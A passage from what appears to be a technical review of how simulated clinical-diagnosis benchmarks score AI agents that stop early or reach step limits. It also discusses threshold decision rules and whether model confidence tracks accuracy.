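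None of these simulators refers a case at the limit. Wu and Rus's controller can refer cases, and Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested another form of referral in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. They ran an agent five times on each of 551 simulated hospital cases and measured how well the five diagnoses agreed. If the agent handled only the cases with agreement of at least 0.90 and referred the rest, it would keep 49.4% of all cases and diagnose 98.9% of those it kept correctly.

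Disagreement between runs triggers the referral here, but a turn limit could trigger it too. Referral would send clinicians many patients whom the agent had diagnosed correctly. Based on the counts that Zhang and colleagues give, the agent was also right in about 82% of the cases it would have referred.

### Scoring the same 100 cases in different ways

How cases that reach the limit are scored can determine which of two agents looks better. In a hypothetical example, two agents work through the same 100 cases. Agent A stops by itself in 80 cases and gets 60 of them right. In the other 20 it reaches the limit and the simulator forces a diagnosis, which is right in 5. Agent B always stops by itself and gets 66 right. Agent A therefore scores 65% if the forced diagnoses count, just below Agent B's 66%, but 75% if the cases that reached the limit are excluded.

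| Treatment of A's 20 unfinished cases | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the forced diagnoses | 65 of 100 (65%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | B |
| Score them as wrong | 60 of 100 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | B |
| Exclude them | 60 of 80 (75%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | A |

The one-point difference in the first row is too small to be meaningful. If a program instead took A's last leading hypothesis as the answer, and that hypothesis was right in 7 of the 20 cases, A would lead by one point.

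A's nine-point lead in the last row is larger but may be just as meaningless. If B got 6 of A's 20 unfinished cases right, it got 60 of the other 80 right, the same number as A. The lead would come entirely from leaving out cases that were hard for both agents. Excluding unfinished cases also rewards an agent for not finishing difficult ones, while scoring unfinished cases as wrong encourages it to guess before the limit.

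When agents can refer cases, a single percentage isn't enough to compare them. If A referred its 20 unfinished cases, it would diagnose 80 patients and misdiagnose 20 of them (25%), while B would diagnose all 100 and misdiagnose 34 (34%). Which agent a hospital should prefer depends on how many referrals its clinicians can handle and how much harm the errors do.

Exclusion can be fair if it removes the same cases for everyone. When Wu and colleagues compared agents with emergency physicians, they dropped 70 of the physicians' 377 submissions because the physician made fewer than two requests or took less than 30 seconds. These submissions averaged 1.80 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for the rest, so including them would have lowered the physicians' average to about 2.53. The dropped cases were also somewhat harder than usual for the agents, which scored 0.43 points below their own averages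 on them. But Wu and colleagues published the rule and the number of cases dropped, and scored the agents on the same 307 remaining cases.

### When a forced diagnosis looks like a confident one

In EDBench-CP, the agent lists a primary diagnosis followed by any secondary ones, and the format is the same whether it chose to answer at step 4 or was forced to at step 20. The format has no field for confidence or the reason the agent stopped. The grader sees only this list and is told that an emergency physician wrote it. Hiding the source makes the grading fairer, but a doctor treating the patient needs to know whether the agent had finished its workup.

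The agent's instructions add to the ambiguity by allowing it to answer "undifferentiated / non-cardiac chest pain" once it has reasonably excluded the dangerous causes. After a clear scan and two normal troponins, that answer is reassuring. But an agent that runs out of steps can give the same answer without having excluded anything. In the example, a doctor who assumed the dangerous causes had been excluded might send the woman home with a clot in her lung.

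An empty answer would probably be safer for the patient than a seriously wrong one, because somebody would notice that it was empty. But EDBench-CP gives both a score of 1, and both count as what Wu and colleagues call a dangerous miss if the patient has a time-critical disease. A guess can therefore never score lower than no answer, and an agent trained on this scale would learn to guess.

A forced diagnosis can still be good, so it would be a mistake to discard every answer given at the limit. An agent might find a clot at step 6, waste the remaining steps on repeated requests, and then give a correct and well-supported answer at step 20. Hulu-Med often reached the limit but had fewer dangerous misses than eight of the other nine models.

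A better solution is to label the answer. For the woman with chest pain, it could read: "Step limit reached. Muscular pain is most likely, but pulmonary embolism has not been excluded. No D-dimer result; CT scan not done." The program already tracks whether the agent has reached the limit and which requests returned nothing, so it could add those parts without relying on the model. The agent would have to supply the list of diseases not yet excluded, and that list could be wrong.

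### Answers in the wrong format

A case can also end without a diagnosis because the agent doesn't follow the required format. EDBench-CP looks for a line that starts with "ACTION:" or "DIAGNOSE:". Three replies such as "the most likely cause is pulmonary embolism", without either label, end the case with a score of 1. If the patient did have an embolism, the result is a dangerous miss, even though the agent named the disease.

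Long reasoning can have the same effect. When Wu and colleagues gave one model a complete record, it wrote 15,000 characters of reasoning and never produced the diagnosis line. Their prompt for those single-answer runs now allows at most two sentences of reasoning. The grader can also use up its output allowance before it gives a score. When it does, Wu and colleagues run it again with twice the allowance, and every case in their results received a score.

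Format failures matter most when researchers compare large and small models, because smaller models make more of them, as Zeng and colleagues also found. A small model's low score might reflect trouble with the reply format more than poor medical judgement. Format failures also need a different remedy from running out of turns. A program that accepts ordinary prose could recover a diagnosis from a misformatted reply, but an agent that ran out of turns may have no diagnosis to recover.

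### What researchers should report

A reader needs three pieces of information to interpret a score from a simulator with a limit:

- How many cases reached each limit, with format failures counted separately.
- The accuracy of voluntary and forced diagnoses, each with its number of cases.
- The exact fallback, including the message sent to the agent, the number of retries, and the treatment of empty answers and excluded cases.

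For agent A, most of this fits into one line: 80 voluntary diagnoses (60 correct), 20 forced diagnoses (5 correct) and no empty answers. Readers can calculate the score under any rule in the table from these numbers.

The published figures are less complete. Wu and colleagues report that models adapted to medicine reach the step limit far more often than general ones, and they suggest that medical training doesn't teach a model when to stop. But they give only the median and quartiles of episode length, not the share of cases that reached the limit. A quarter of MedGemma's episodes lasted about 19 steps or more, and a quarter of Hulu-Med's reached the 20-step limit. The upper quartile was nine steps or fewer for the other eight models, including Lingshu, the third medical model, so the pattern is clear for only two of the three. Zeng and colleagues count how often their evidence check blocked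 a diagnosis, but not how many cases reached step 50.

Reporting voluntary and forced answers separately would also help explain why agents fail. Zhan and colleagues link the lower accuracy in the active setting to premature diagnoses and inefficient questioning, but their main results combine both kinds of answer. A wrong diagnosis at turn 3 suggests that the agent stopped too early, while one at turn 10 may come from an agent that would have continued if the limit had allowed it. Raising the limit might help in the second case but not in the first, where the agent stopped before reaching it.

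Even if accuracy were reported separately for forced diagnoses, a low figure wouldn't prove that the limit caused the errors, because difficult cases take longer and are more likely to reach it. A better test needs each model's diagnoses without any test results and its diagnoses from the complete record, and Wu and colleagues already have both. The diagnoses without test results, which amount to forced diagnoses before the first request, averaged roughly 1.8 out of 5.

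Comparing each forced diagnosis with these two answers would show whether the agent's requests had improved on its first guess. If the forced diagnosis is wrong but the model diagnoses the patient correctly from the complete record, a longer or better workup might have been enough. A higher limit would probably not have helped if the model also gets it wrong with the full record.

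## Stopping on the agent's own judgement

Agents usually stop well before they reach a limit. Unless developers add an outside check, the model alone decides whether it has enough evidence. In ROUNDS-Bench, Zhan and colleagues give the agent one line of instruction on when to stop: "When confident, issue a [Final Diagnosis]." The agent doesn't have to give a probability or name the diseases it has excluded.

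A premature diagnosis can be correct. If the agent treating the woman with chest pain answered "pulmonary embolism" as soon as she described her pain, the diagnosis would be correct but premature, because many patients who describe the same pain have no clot.

### Why confidence is a weak reason to stop

The value-of-information formula implies that the agent should instead stop when no remaining test is worth its cost. To follow this rule, the agent has to consider which results could still change the diagnosis. An agent that goes only by its confidence considers just the diseases already on its list and the evidence it already has, so it may be very confident because it left out the right disease.

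Language models also tend to answer when they shouldn't. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical examination questions. Five frontier models still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the questions, depending on the model. They also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to cause mistakes. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A model that picks a wrong option instead of withholding an answer may well diagnose a patient too soon, although the models weren't working through a patient's case in these tests. Training on examination questions probably contributes to the errors, since such questions always have an answer and nearly always give enough information to find it.

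An agent's confidence can also grow without good reason. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces VivaBench, a simulated oral examination in which the agent gives a provisional diagnosis after the history and physical examination, and a final one after the tests. All six models tested tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not those diagnoses were right. An agent that stops when it is confident may therefore stop because it has kept the same diagnosis for several turns, not because a test has confirmed it.

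### Lower accuracy and weaker evidence in ROUNDS-Bench

Zhan and colleagues measured an average loss of 12.75 percentage points across 15 models and 468 cases, but the loss varied widely between models. The evidence behind the diagnoses also got weaker.

For each case, the grader gave the model's three supporting findings a joint score:

- 2 if all three came from replies the agent had received and clearly supported the diagnosis.
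- 1 if only one or two were valid, or if they supported the diagnosis only weakly.
- 0 if the agent had invented them all, or if they contradicted the record or had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

A model's evidence score is the share of its cases that earned a 2. This score fell by an average of 24.36% (apparently also percentage points), almost twice as much as accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, active setting | Change in points | Evidence score, active setting |
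|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.2% | 49.4% | −15.8 | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 48.3% | −11.1 | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2% | 46.2% | −13.0 | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.4% | 39.1% | −10.3 | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 53.4% | 33.9% | −19.5 | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.5% | 34.0% | −8.6 | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% | −23.7 | 16.2% |

The distilled DeepSeek models are small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Both of those in the table were more accurate than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size when given the full record, but less accurate than it when they had to request the evidence. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these models learned to reason about complete problems but not what to ask when information is missing. The results fit that explanation, although trouble with the strict reply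 format could also have lowered their accuracy. Reasoning training isn't always harmful, since Qwen3-32B also has it and lost relatively little accuracy.

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most accurate model in both settings, but its evidence score was about seven points below its accuracy. Zhan and colleagues infer that it gave a correct diagnosis without full support in about 7% of cases. That figure is a minimum, because some of its wrong diagnoses probably had full support, and each of these narrows the gap between the two scores by one case.

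A wrong diagnosis can easily have good evidence. An agent could tell the woman with chest pain that she has a strained muscle and cite her sharp pain, her nearly normal ECG and her normal troponin. All three findings are real and fit the diagnosis. They don't exclude an embolism, but the agent can score well without excluding anything. A high score therefore shows that the agent reported its evidence honestly, but the agent may still have stopped without enough evidence.

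Another weakness is that the grading prompt's wording requires findings to have support in the case, but doesn't require the agent to have requested them. The score therefore relies on a separate step that matches each finding to the transcript. If that step is lenient, an agent could get credit for a finding it guessed.

### Other explanations for the drop

Zhan and colleagues note that many cases went from fully correct to wrong rather than to partly correct, and take this as a sign that models don't become more cautious when they have less evidence. Premature diagnosis is a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy, but their experiment doesn't isolate it.

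The prompt encourages early stopping. It tells the agent to gather only the necessary information and to order tests only when the diagnosis requires them. After a refused request, it suggests trying an alternative or giving the diagnosis if the evidence is sufficient. The agents may therefore stop early partly because they are following instructions. Running the same models with an instruction to rule out the main alternative diagnoses first would show how much the prompt contributes.

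The turn limit may also account for some errors. Accuracy fell most in neurology and in metabolic and kidney disease. Metabolic and kidney diagnoses often depend on a combination of laboratory results, and the agent can order only one test per turn, so it could easily use up its ten turns before it had them all. Zhan and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so it's unclear how much of the drop it explains.

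DeepSeek-v3 was both one of the tested models and the grader, which makes the ranking somewhat uncertain. This matters less for the average drop, because the same model graded both settings. In the paper's text, DeepSeek-v3 has the highest evidence score, at 54.3%, but the results table lists 50.2%, which is lower than the scores of two Qwen3 models.

### Removing the choice of tests

Researchers can study stopping in isolation by fixing the order of the evidence, so that the agent decides only whether to wait or answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,050 published cases. On each turn, the model received one new finding and either waited for the next or chose one of ten diagnoses. For each case, three other models had independently marked the first turn on which the evidence ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the study kept only the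 cases where all three agreed. An answer before that turn counted as too early.

They ran seven of the models with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. The accuracy figures in the table cover only cases where the model gave an answer.

| Model | Too early, no reasoning | Too early, with reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
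| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Qwen3-8B almost always answered too early, and its accuracy was about the same as random guessing among ten options. Surprisingly, written reasoning made every model answer earlier. Perhaps listing the evidence for a diagnosis makes a model more likely to settle on it. But the effect is so large and uniform that part of it may come from how the experiment combines reasoning with a fixed reply format.

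Some models wait too long to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in 11.3% of cases, but in 59.8% it was still waiting when the evidence ran out, which Feng and colleagues counted as failures. Its accuracy over all cases was 34.2%. A prompt that makes an agent more cautious could therefore reduce premature diagnoses but leave more cases with no diagnosis.

The strongest evidence that early stopping causes errors comes from an intervention by Feng and colleagues. They took the cases where a model had answered too early, changed every early answer to "wait", and let the model decide for itself once the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points across nine models. The model, the patient and the order of the evidence were the same in both runs, so the gain must come from the delay and the extra findings it allowed. Replacing early answers this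 way can't serve as a stopping rule in a clinic, because it relies on labels made using the correct diagnosis.

These cases may exaggerate the problem. Feng and colleagues removed cases that models could solve from superficial clues, where an early answer would have been right. They also counted the evidence as sufficient only once it ruled out nine alternatives, which happened on average at finding 21 of 26. Few doctors would insist on that before naming a disease.

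Agents are also more likely to answer prematurely when they are asked for the diagnosis early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released the evidence for 1,035 cases in pieces and varied when they asked for the diagnosis. Asking later reduced premature answers and improved accuracy at the first answer by up to 62.6%. Most simulators let the agent give its final diagnosis on any turn, which may also encourage early answers.

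### The right diagnosis without the right scans

*DDx-TRACE* measures how often an agent has both a correct diagnosis and the scans that support it. It covers 191 brain and spine cases from a European teaching collection. At least two physicians labelled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary.

Let D_t be the grade for the agent's top diagnosis on turn t, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let E_t be the share of the essential scans it has seen by then. The benchmark defines two times:

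`T_guess = min { t : D_t ≥ 2/3 }`

`T_clin = min { t : D_t ≥ 2/3 and E_t = 1 }`

T_clin is the first turn with a well-supported diagnosis. T_guess is the first turn on which the agent ranks the correct diagnosis first, whether or not it has seen the essential scans. If the agent in the chest pain example ranks pulmonary embolism first after hearing about the pain, T_guess is 1. The scan that confirms it arrives on turn 4, so if that is the only essential test, T_clin is 4. An agent that gave that diagnosis on turn 2 would be correct but would never reach T_clin.

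| Model | Imaging requests per case | Essential scans seen | Final diagnosis score (0 to 1) | Cases with a supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 77% | 0.54 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 72% | 0.55 | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 | 71% | 0.42 | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 72% | 0.43 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.8 | 60% | 0.30 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.5 | 43% | 0.35 | 3.1% |
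| MedGemma 27B | 4.7 | 58% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

GPT-5.4 Mini is the clearest example of an agent that stops too soon. It used only a quarter of its six requests, so the limit can't explain why it stopped. Its final diagnoses scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B's, but it reached a supported diagnosis only a third as often. In one case, it correctly diagnosed caudal regression syndrome, in which the lower spine doesn't develop fully, after making an invalid request and without seeing the relevant MRI scans. Grading only the final answer would have given this case full marks.

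The prompt in *DDx-TRACE* also encourages economy, but all the models received the same prompt, and most requested about twice as many scans as GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt alone therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini stopped so early.

Requesting more scans doesn't guarantee a better result. MedGemma 27B requested three times as many as GPT-5.4 Mini but reached a supported diagnosis even less often. More than half of its requests returned nothing, and it rarely named the right disease even when it had seen useful scans. Telling MedGemma to keep going longer would probably have helped little.

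The percentages depend on which scans count as essential. Two physicians gave a scan the same label 75% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was modest (a kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). They mostly disagreed about whether a scan was essential or optional. Senior physicians made the final decision, but a single debatable label can still make a reasonable workup count as unsupported. The best model's 30.9% is therefore stronger evidence that the gap between right answers and complete workups is wide than it is of the gap's exact size.

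Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, but it also graded the diagnoses and led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about ten cases, so its ranking calls for some caution. The grader can't have affected the count of essential scans, because a program without a language model matches requests to scans.

### Poor requests or poor reading of the scans

An agent may give an unsupported or wrong diagnosis because it stopped too early, requested the wrong scans, or saw the right scan and missed the abnormality. To help separate these causes, *DDx-TRACE* tested five models, including the three shown here, on the cases under different conditions. The numbers are final diagnosis scores.

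| Condition | Average of five models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-35B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only, no scans | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Agent requests scans (the normal test) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| All scans at once | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| All scans, one at a time in the physicians' order | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Agent requests scans and gets an expert's written findings with each | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

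Giving the models every scan raised the average score by only 0.03 to 0.05, even though they no longer had to choose requests or decide when to stop. The average rose by 0.19 when they still had to request scans but got an expert's description of each one. Reading the images seems to be the bigger obstacle for most of these models.

These results probably understate the harm of stopping early, though, because extra scans are of little use to a model that can't read them. A model that could read them would presumably gain more from seeing them all. The experiments don't test this, since no condition includes both every scan and every expert finding. Written findings also improved the models' requests, increasing the share of essential scans they saw from 64% to 73%, presumably because understanding one scan helps an agent choose the next.

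Qwen3.5-35B's results give a better idea of how much early stopping lowers a model's score. It normally requested 1.9 scans per case, and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.39 when it was given every scan for the case in the physicians' order. Gemini 3 Flash, which normally requested almost twice as many scans, gained only 0.04. GPT-5.4 Mini, the most obvious candidate for this test, wasn't among the five models tested.

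### Failure types in VivaBench

VivaBench also tests how models fail when limits aren't the main constraint. Chiu and colleagues allowed up to 20 steps, including at most ten questions to the patient, five physical examinations, three imaging requests and three other test orders. The six models averaged between 5.5 and 8.9 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 69% of cases when it had the full record and in 35% when it had to gather the information itself.

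That gap comes partly from the scoring. In the active setting, a correct diagnosis counts only if the agent also ordered at least one relevant test, and the full-context setting has no such condition. The requirement is sensible, but it makes the two percentages hard to compare.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause:

| Type of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
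| Considering the wrong diseases | 348 | 47% |
| Premature diagnosis | 291 | 39% |
| Inadequate tests | 90 | 12% |
| Wrong diagnostic code | 9 | 1% |

Premature diagnosis is common in this sample, but the categories overlap. An agent that never considers the right disease will also stop before testing for it, and the sorting model could reasonably put that case in either of the first two groups.

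The published transcripts show the same overlap. In the example of premature diagnosis, a 28-year-old man had severe pain in his upper abdomen. The agent suspected pancreatitis, with an ulcer as the second possibility, and wrote that he needed blood tests and an ultrasound. The blood tests confirmed pancreatitis, and the agent gave that diagnosis with a confidence of 1.0. It never ordered the ultrasound or looked for an ulcer, which turned out to be the cause.

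In the example of inadequate tests, a 63-year-old man had a drooping face and numbness. The agent suspected a stroke in the brainstem and noted that an MRI would be ideal, but it ordered a CT scan, which often misses strokes in that area. The CT scan showed no new damage. The agent then diagnosed a temporary loss of blood flow and stopped without ordering the MRI, but the man had had a brainstem stroke.

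Both agents had named a useful test and then stopped without ordering it, though Chiu and colleagues put these cases in different categories. Neither seems to have lacked the medical knowledge to continue. A simple outside check could compare the tests an agent has called for in its reasoning with those it has ordered.

### When an early answer is good enough

A correct early diagnosis can simply be efficient. Experienced doctors recognise some diseases at a glance, and a test that couldn't change the diagnosis would only add cost and delay. In EDBench-CP, the most accurate of the ten agents also spent the least and typically finished in four steps. Measures that require every essential scan or count a correct answer as premature can penalise good judgement.

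But one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether stopping was wise. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 20 of 100 patients like the woman with chest pain have a pulmonary embolism, 30 have a heart attack and 50 have muscular pain. An agent that diagnosed an embolism in all of them without testing would be right 20 times, and in those cases stopping early would look efficient. It would also miss 30 heart attacks and expose 50 people with a harmless condition to blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

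Early stopping should therefore be judged by how often an agent is right across all the cases where it stops early. So far the results are poor. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its reasoning in Feng and colleagues' experiment, it answered early in 94% of cases, and only 37% of its answers were correct. Those cases were selected to be difficult, so accuracy might be much higher for ordinary patients. An agent's confidence can't show whether its early answer is correct for a particular patient, so confidence is also of limited use for deciding which patients to refer.

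The value of an early guess also depends on the agent's role. If a doctor wants to know what to test for next, an early guess of pulmonary embolism is useful, and T_guess is a reasonable measure of how quickly the agent helps. If the doctor will treat the patient based on the answer, diagnosing an embolism without a scan saves little. A careful doctor would order the scan anyway, and a less careful one might not notice it was missing.

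For that second use, the doctor needs evidence that is easy to check. Three supporting findings, as in ROUNDS-Bench, help, but they can also make a wrong diagnosis look well founded. An agent that chooses to stop should also list the dangerous diseases it hasn't excluded, as should an agent that reaches its limit.

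## Rules that check whether the evidence is sufficient

An instruction to stop "when confident" doesn't define how much evidence is enough. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) provides a definition for medicine, with a rule for when a doctor should treat a patient, withhold treatment, or order another test first. The rule depends on the consequences of each choice, so testing can end while the diagnosis is still quite uncertain.

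### When to treat and when to test

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treatment brings a benefit B if she has it and does harm H if she doesn't. Treating beats not treating when p · B is larger than (1 − p) · H, which gives the treatment threshold:

`p > H / (H + B)`

For the woman with chest pain, the disease is pulmonary embolism and the treatment is a blood thinner. Suppose treating a real clot does ten times as much good as needless treatment does harm (B = 10, H = 1). The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. If her chance of a clot is 20% and no test is available, a doctor should treat her because 20% is above the threshold.

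A test adds a third choice. Suppose the CT scan has the same hit rate (s = 90%) and false-alarm rate (f = 10%) as before. Let its cost c be 0.2 on the same scale. This is more than in the earlier example, to allow for radiation and delay. Comparing the expected losses gives two thresholds:

`testing threshold = (f·H + c) / (f·H + s·B) = 0.3 / 9.1 = 3.3%`

`test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)·H − c) / ((1 − f)·H + (1 − s)·B) = 0.7 / 1.9 = 37%`

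The doctor should scan only if the probability of disease is between 3.3% and 37%. Below that range she should neither scan nor treat, and above it she should treat without scanning. At 20%, the expected loss is 2.0 for doing nothing, 0.8 for treating at once and 0.48 for scanning first. The scan moves the probability either to 69%, where she should treat, or to 2.7%, where she should not, so testing ends after either result. Lowering the scan's cost to 0.05 would widen the range for scanning to between 1.6% and 45%.

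Stopping at a fixed confidence level leads to different decisions. An agent that stops at 95% confidence would keep testing after the scan had shown a clot, because its confidence would be only 69%. But it would stop once it was 95% sure of muscular pain, even if the remaining 5% were all embolism, a probability above the testing threshold.

The approach is limited for a diagnostic agent because it covers only one disease and one treatment at a time, and someone must quantify the harms. Most simulators also require only a diagnosis, so the agent has no information about how the diagnosis will be used.

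### Looking more than one test ahead

The value of a test can depend on the ones that come after it. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, handle this with a standard method that starts from the last possible test and works backwards. Let X_t be the probability of disease at stage t, ℓ(X_t) the expected loss of the best decision available now, and c_t the cost of the next test. The smallest loss the doctor can expect from stage t onwards is:

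`V_t = min { ℓ(X_t), c_t + E[V_(t+1)] }`

At the last stage T, the doctor can order no more tests, so V_T = ℓ(X_T). The doctor stops at the first stage where deciding now incurs no more loss than continuing.

Suppose a D-dimer is available for the woman after all. It costs 0.01, and it is raised in 95% of patients with a clot and in 50% of those without one. (These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the two tests err independently.) The calculation begins with what to do after the D-dimer result:

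| D-dimer result (and its probability) | Chance of embolism | Loss if the doctor decides now | Loss if she scans first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised (0.59) | 32% | 0.68 | 0.59 | Scan |
| Normal (0.41) | 2.4% | 0.24 | 0.32 | Stop without treating |

Starting with the D-dimer therefore has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.24 = 0.46, slightly lower than the 0.48 for scanning at once. A rule that looks only one test ahead sends every patient for a scan, because it calculates the loss of starting with the D-dimer as if the doctor had to decide straight after it, which gives 0.51.

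Foo and Chang applied the idea to existing datasets, using simple statistical models rather than language models. For the three datasets shown here, the scoring penalizes a missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm and adds a small invented penalty for each later stage. As before, the area under the curve measures how well the predicted risks rank patients.

| Data | Information at stages 1, 2 and 3 | Area under the curve | Total loss | Best stage |
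|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, 569 patients | Three increasingly full sets of cell measurements | 0.985, 0.987, 0.995 | 0.154, 0.152, 0.116 | 3 |
| Heart disease, 303 patients | Resting examination, exercise test, imaging | 0.820, 0.861, 0.898 | 0.486, 0.444, 0.476 | 2 |
| Diabetes, 768 patients | Basic screen, family history and pregnancies, other measurements | 0.827, 0.839, 0.835 | 0.446, 0.447, 0.478 | 1 |

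In the heart data, imaging gave the most accurate predictions, but it lowered the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008 and added 0.04 in cost. In the diabetes data, the first two stages were practically tied.

In these results, Foo and Chang choose one stage for all patients, though the formula is meant for individuals. Imaging changed the recommended action for 12% of the heart patients, and a doctor would want to know which ones. Foo and Chang also approximate the cost of continuing by treating the next stage as the last. This overstates the cost, so any error is towards stopping early, though they call the approximation conservative.

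The hard part for a language model is estimating E[V_(t+1)], which requires a probability for every possible result. These probabilities must be coherent, meaning that the average of the possible next risks, weighted by probability, equals the current risk. Foo and Chang test this by grouping patients with similar current risks and checking that the next change averages about zero. Anyone who logs an agent's probabilities could run the same check. The kidney disease example from Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would fail it.

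### Asking the model how sure it is

Most agent developers skip this calculation and use a single confidence rating. The best-known early example is *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned medical examination questions into interviews. The model starts with the usual opening information and the answer options. Before each turn, a separate prompt tells it to judge whether it has enough information to answer. *MediQ* tested three forms of reply: a number from 0 to 1, a yes or no, and a five-point scale. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model answers. Otherwise it asks the patient one question, adds the reply to the record, and rates itself again. In the best version, the model writes out its reasons before rating itself on the five-point scale, and three such ratings are averaged.

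The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening information only, no questions allowed | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| Free to ask or answer, no confidence prompt | 42.2% | 55.1% |
| Best confidence rule | 50.2% | 60.9% |
| Complete case | 55.8% | 84.7% |

Allowing GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to ask questions made both models worse. In most cases they asked nothing, and when they did ask, unanswerable and repeated questions cluttered the record. With the confidence rule, both did better than they had without questions. The rule recovered nearly half of what GPT-3.5 lost by not seeing the complete case, but less than a tenth of what Llama 3 70B lost. Li and colleagues reported the result for the best threshold they found, which makes the rule look better than it would in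 a hospital, where the threshold would have to be chosen in advance.

Raising the threshold led to more questions and higher accuracy. When every patient was asked the same number of questions, accuracy eventually fell as that number rose, so the ratings gave some indication of when a particular patient needed more. Better timing explains only part of the gain, though. Written reasons also helped, mainly when the model could read them while composing its next question, because they named what was missing. *KnowGuard* (2025) similarly criticises confidence rules for reacting to doubt without having the model investigate what it doesn't know.

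### Does confidence follow accuracy?

A confidence threshold works only if high ratings go with correct diagnoses at every turn. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested this on 583 cases by revealing about 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each one. They compared 27 ways of measuring the confidence of Llama 3.1 and, where the method allowed, GPT-4.1. Some methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, some measure how often repeated answers agree, and some ask the model for a score.

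In one dataset, GPT-4.1's stated confidence, averaged over all patients, rose almost exactly in step with its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.989 across the six levels. Its confidence was much less useful for distinguishing right from wrong individual diagnoses, with an area under the curve of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance. The second figure is the relevant one for a stopping rule, because the rule has to decide about one patient at a time.

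Averaging word probabilities can make a diagnosis look more certain than it is, because the later pieces of a term are often easy to predict from the first. One model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a drug reaction, which it writes in five pieces. It gave the first piece, "Ant", a low probability, but the other pieces were almost certain to follow, so the average was 0.754.

Ren and colleagues then used several of these measures as stopping rules in simulated consultations. Their own method, MedConf, retrieves reference texts on the suspected disease, lists the expected symptoms and how important each one is, and marks each as supported by, contradicted by or missing from what the patient has reported. The model bases its score on that list.

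| Confidence measure | Average utterances per consultation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The choice of measure changed the length of the interview almost fivefold. Some of that difference may come from where the threshold falls on each scale, since a higher threshold would presumably have kept the first agent asking for longer. The more interesting result is that MedConf led to shorter interviews than stated confidence with the same accuracy. MedConf was also steadier. When Ren and colleagues added reworded copies of what the patient had already reported, stated confidence in the same case varied by about 48% of its average, compared with 12% for MedConf.

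The problem seems to persist in newer models. Feng and colleagues, who fixed the order of the evidence and let models choose only when to answer, also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They took confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the ten possible diagnoses. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 31 percentage points without written reasoning and 74 with it, and reasoning widened the gap in all seven models tested. In *MediQ*, written reasons made confidence more accurate, but that older result may not hold for newer models.

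When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the point of sufficient evidence, between 29% and 53% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. A confidence threshold could therefore end the same patient's workup with different diagnoses, depending on which result came back first. In the multi-turn benchmark by Fang and colleagues, laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer, even when the instructions were to wait. Wu and Rus point out that an uncalibrated threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate or share of cases the agent will diagnose.

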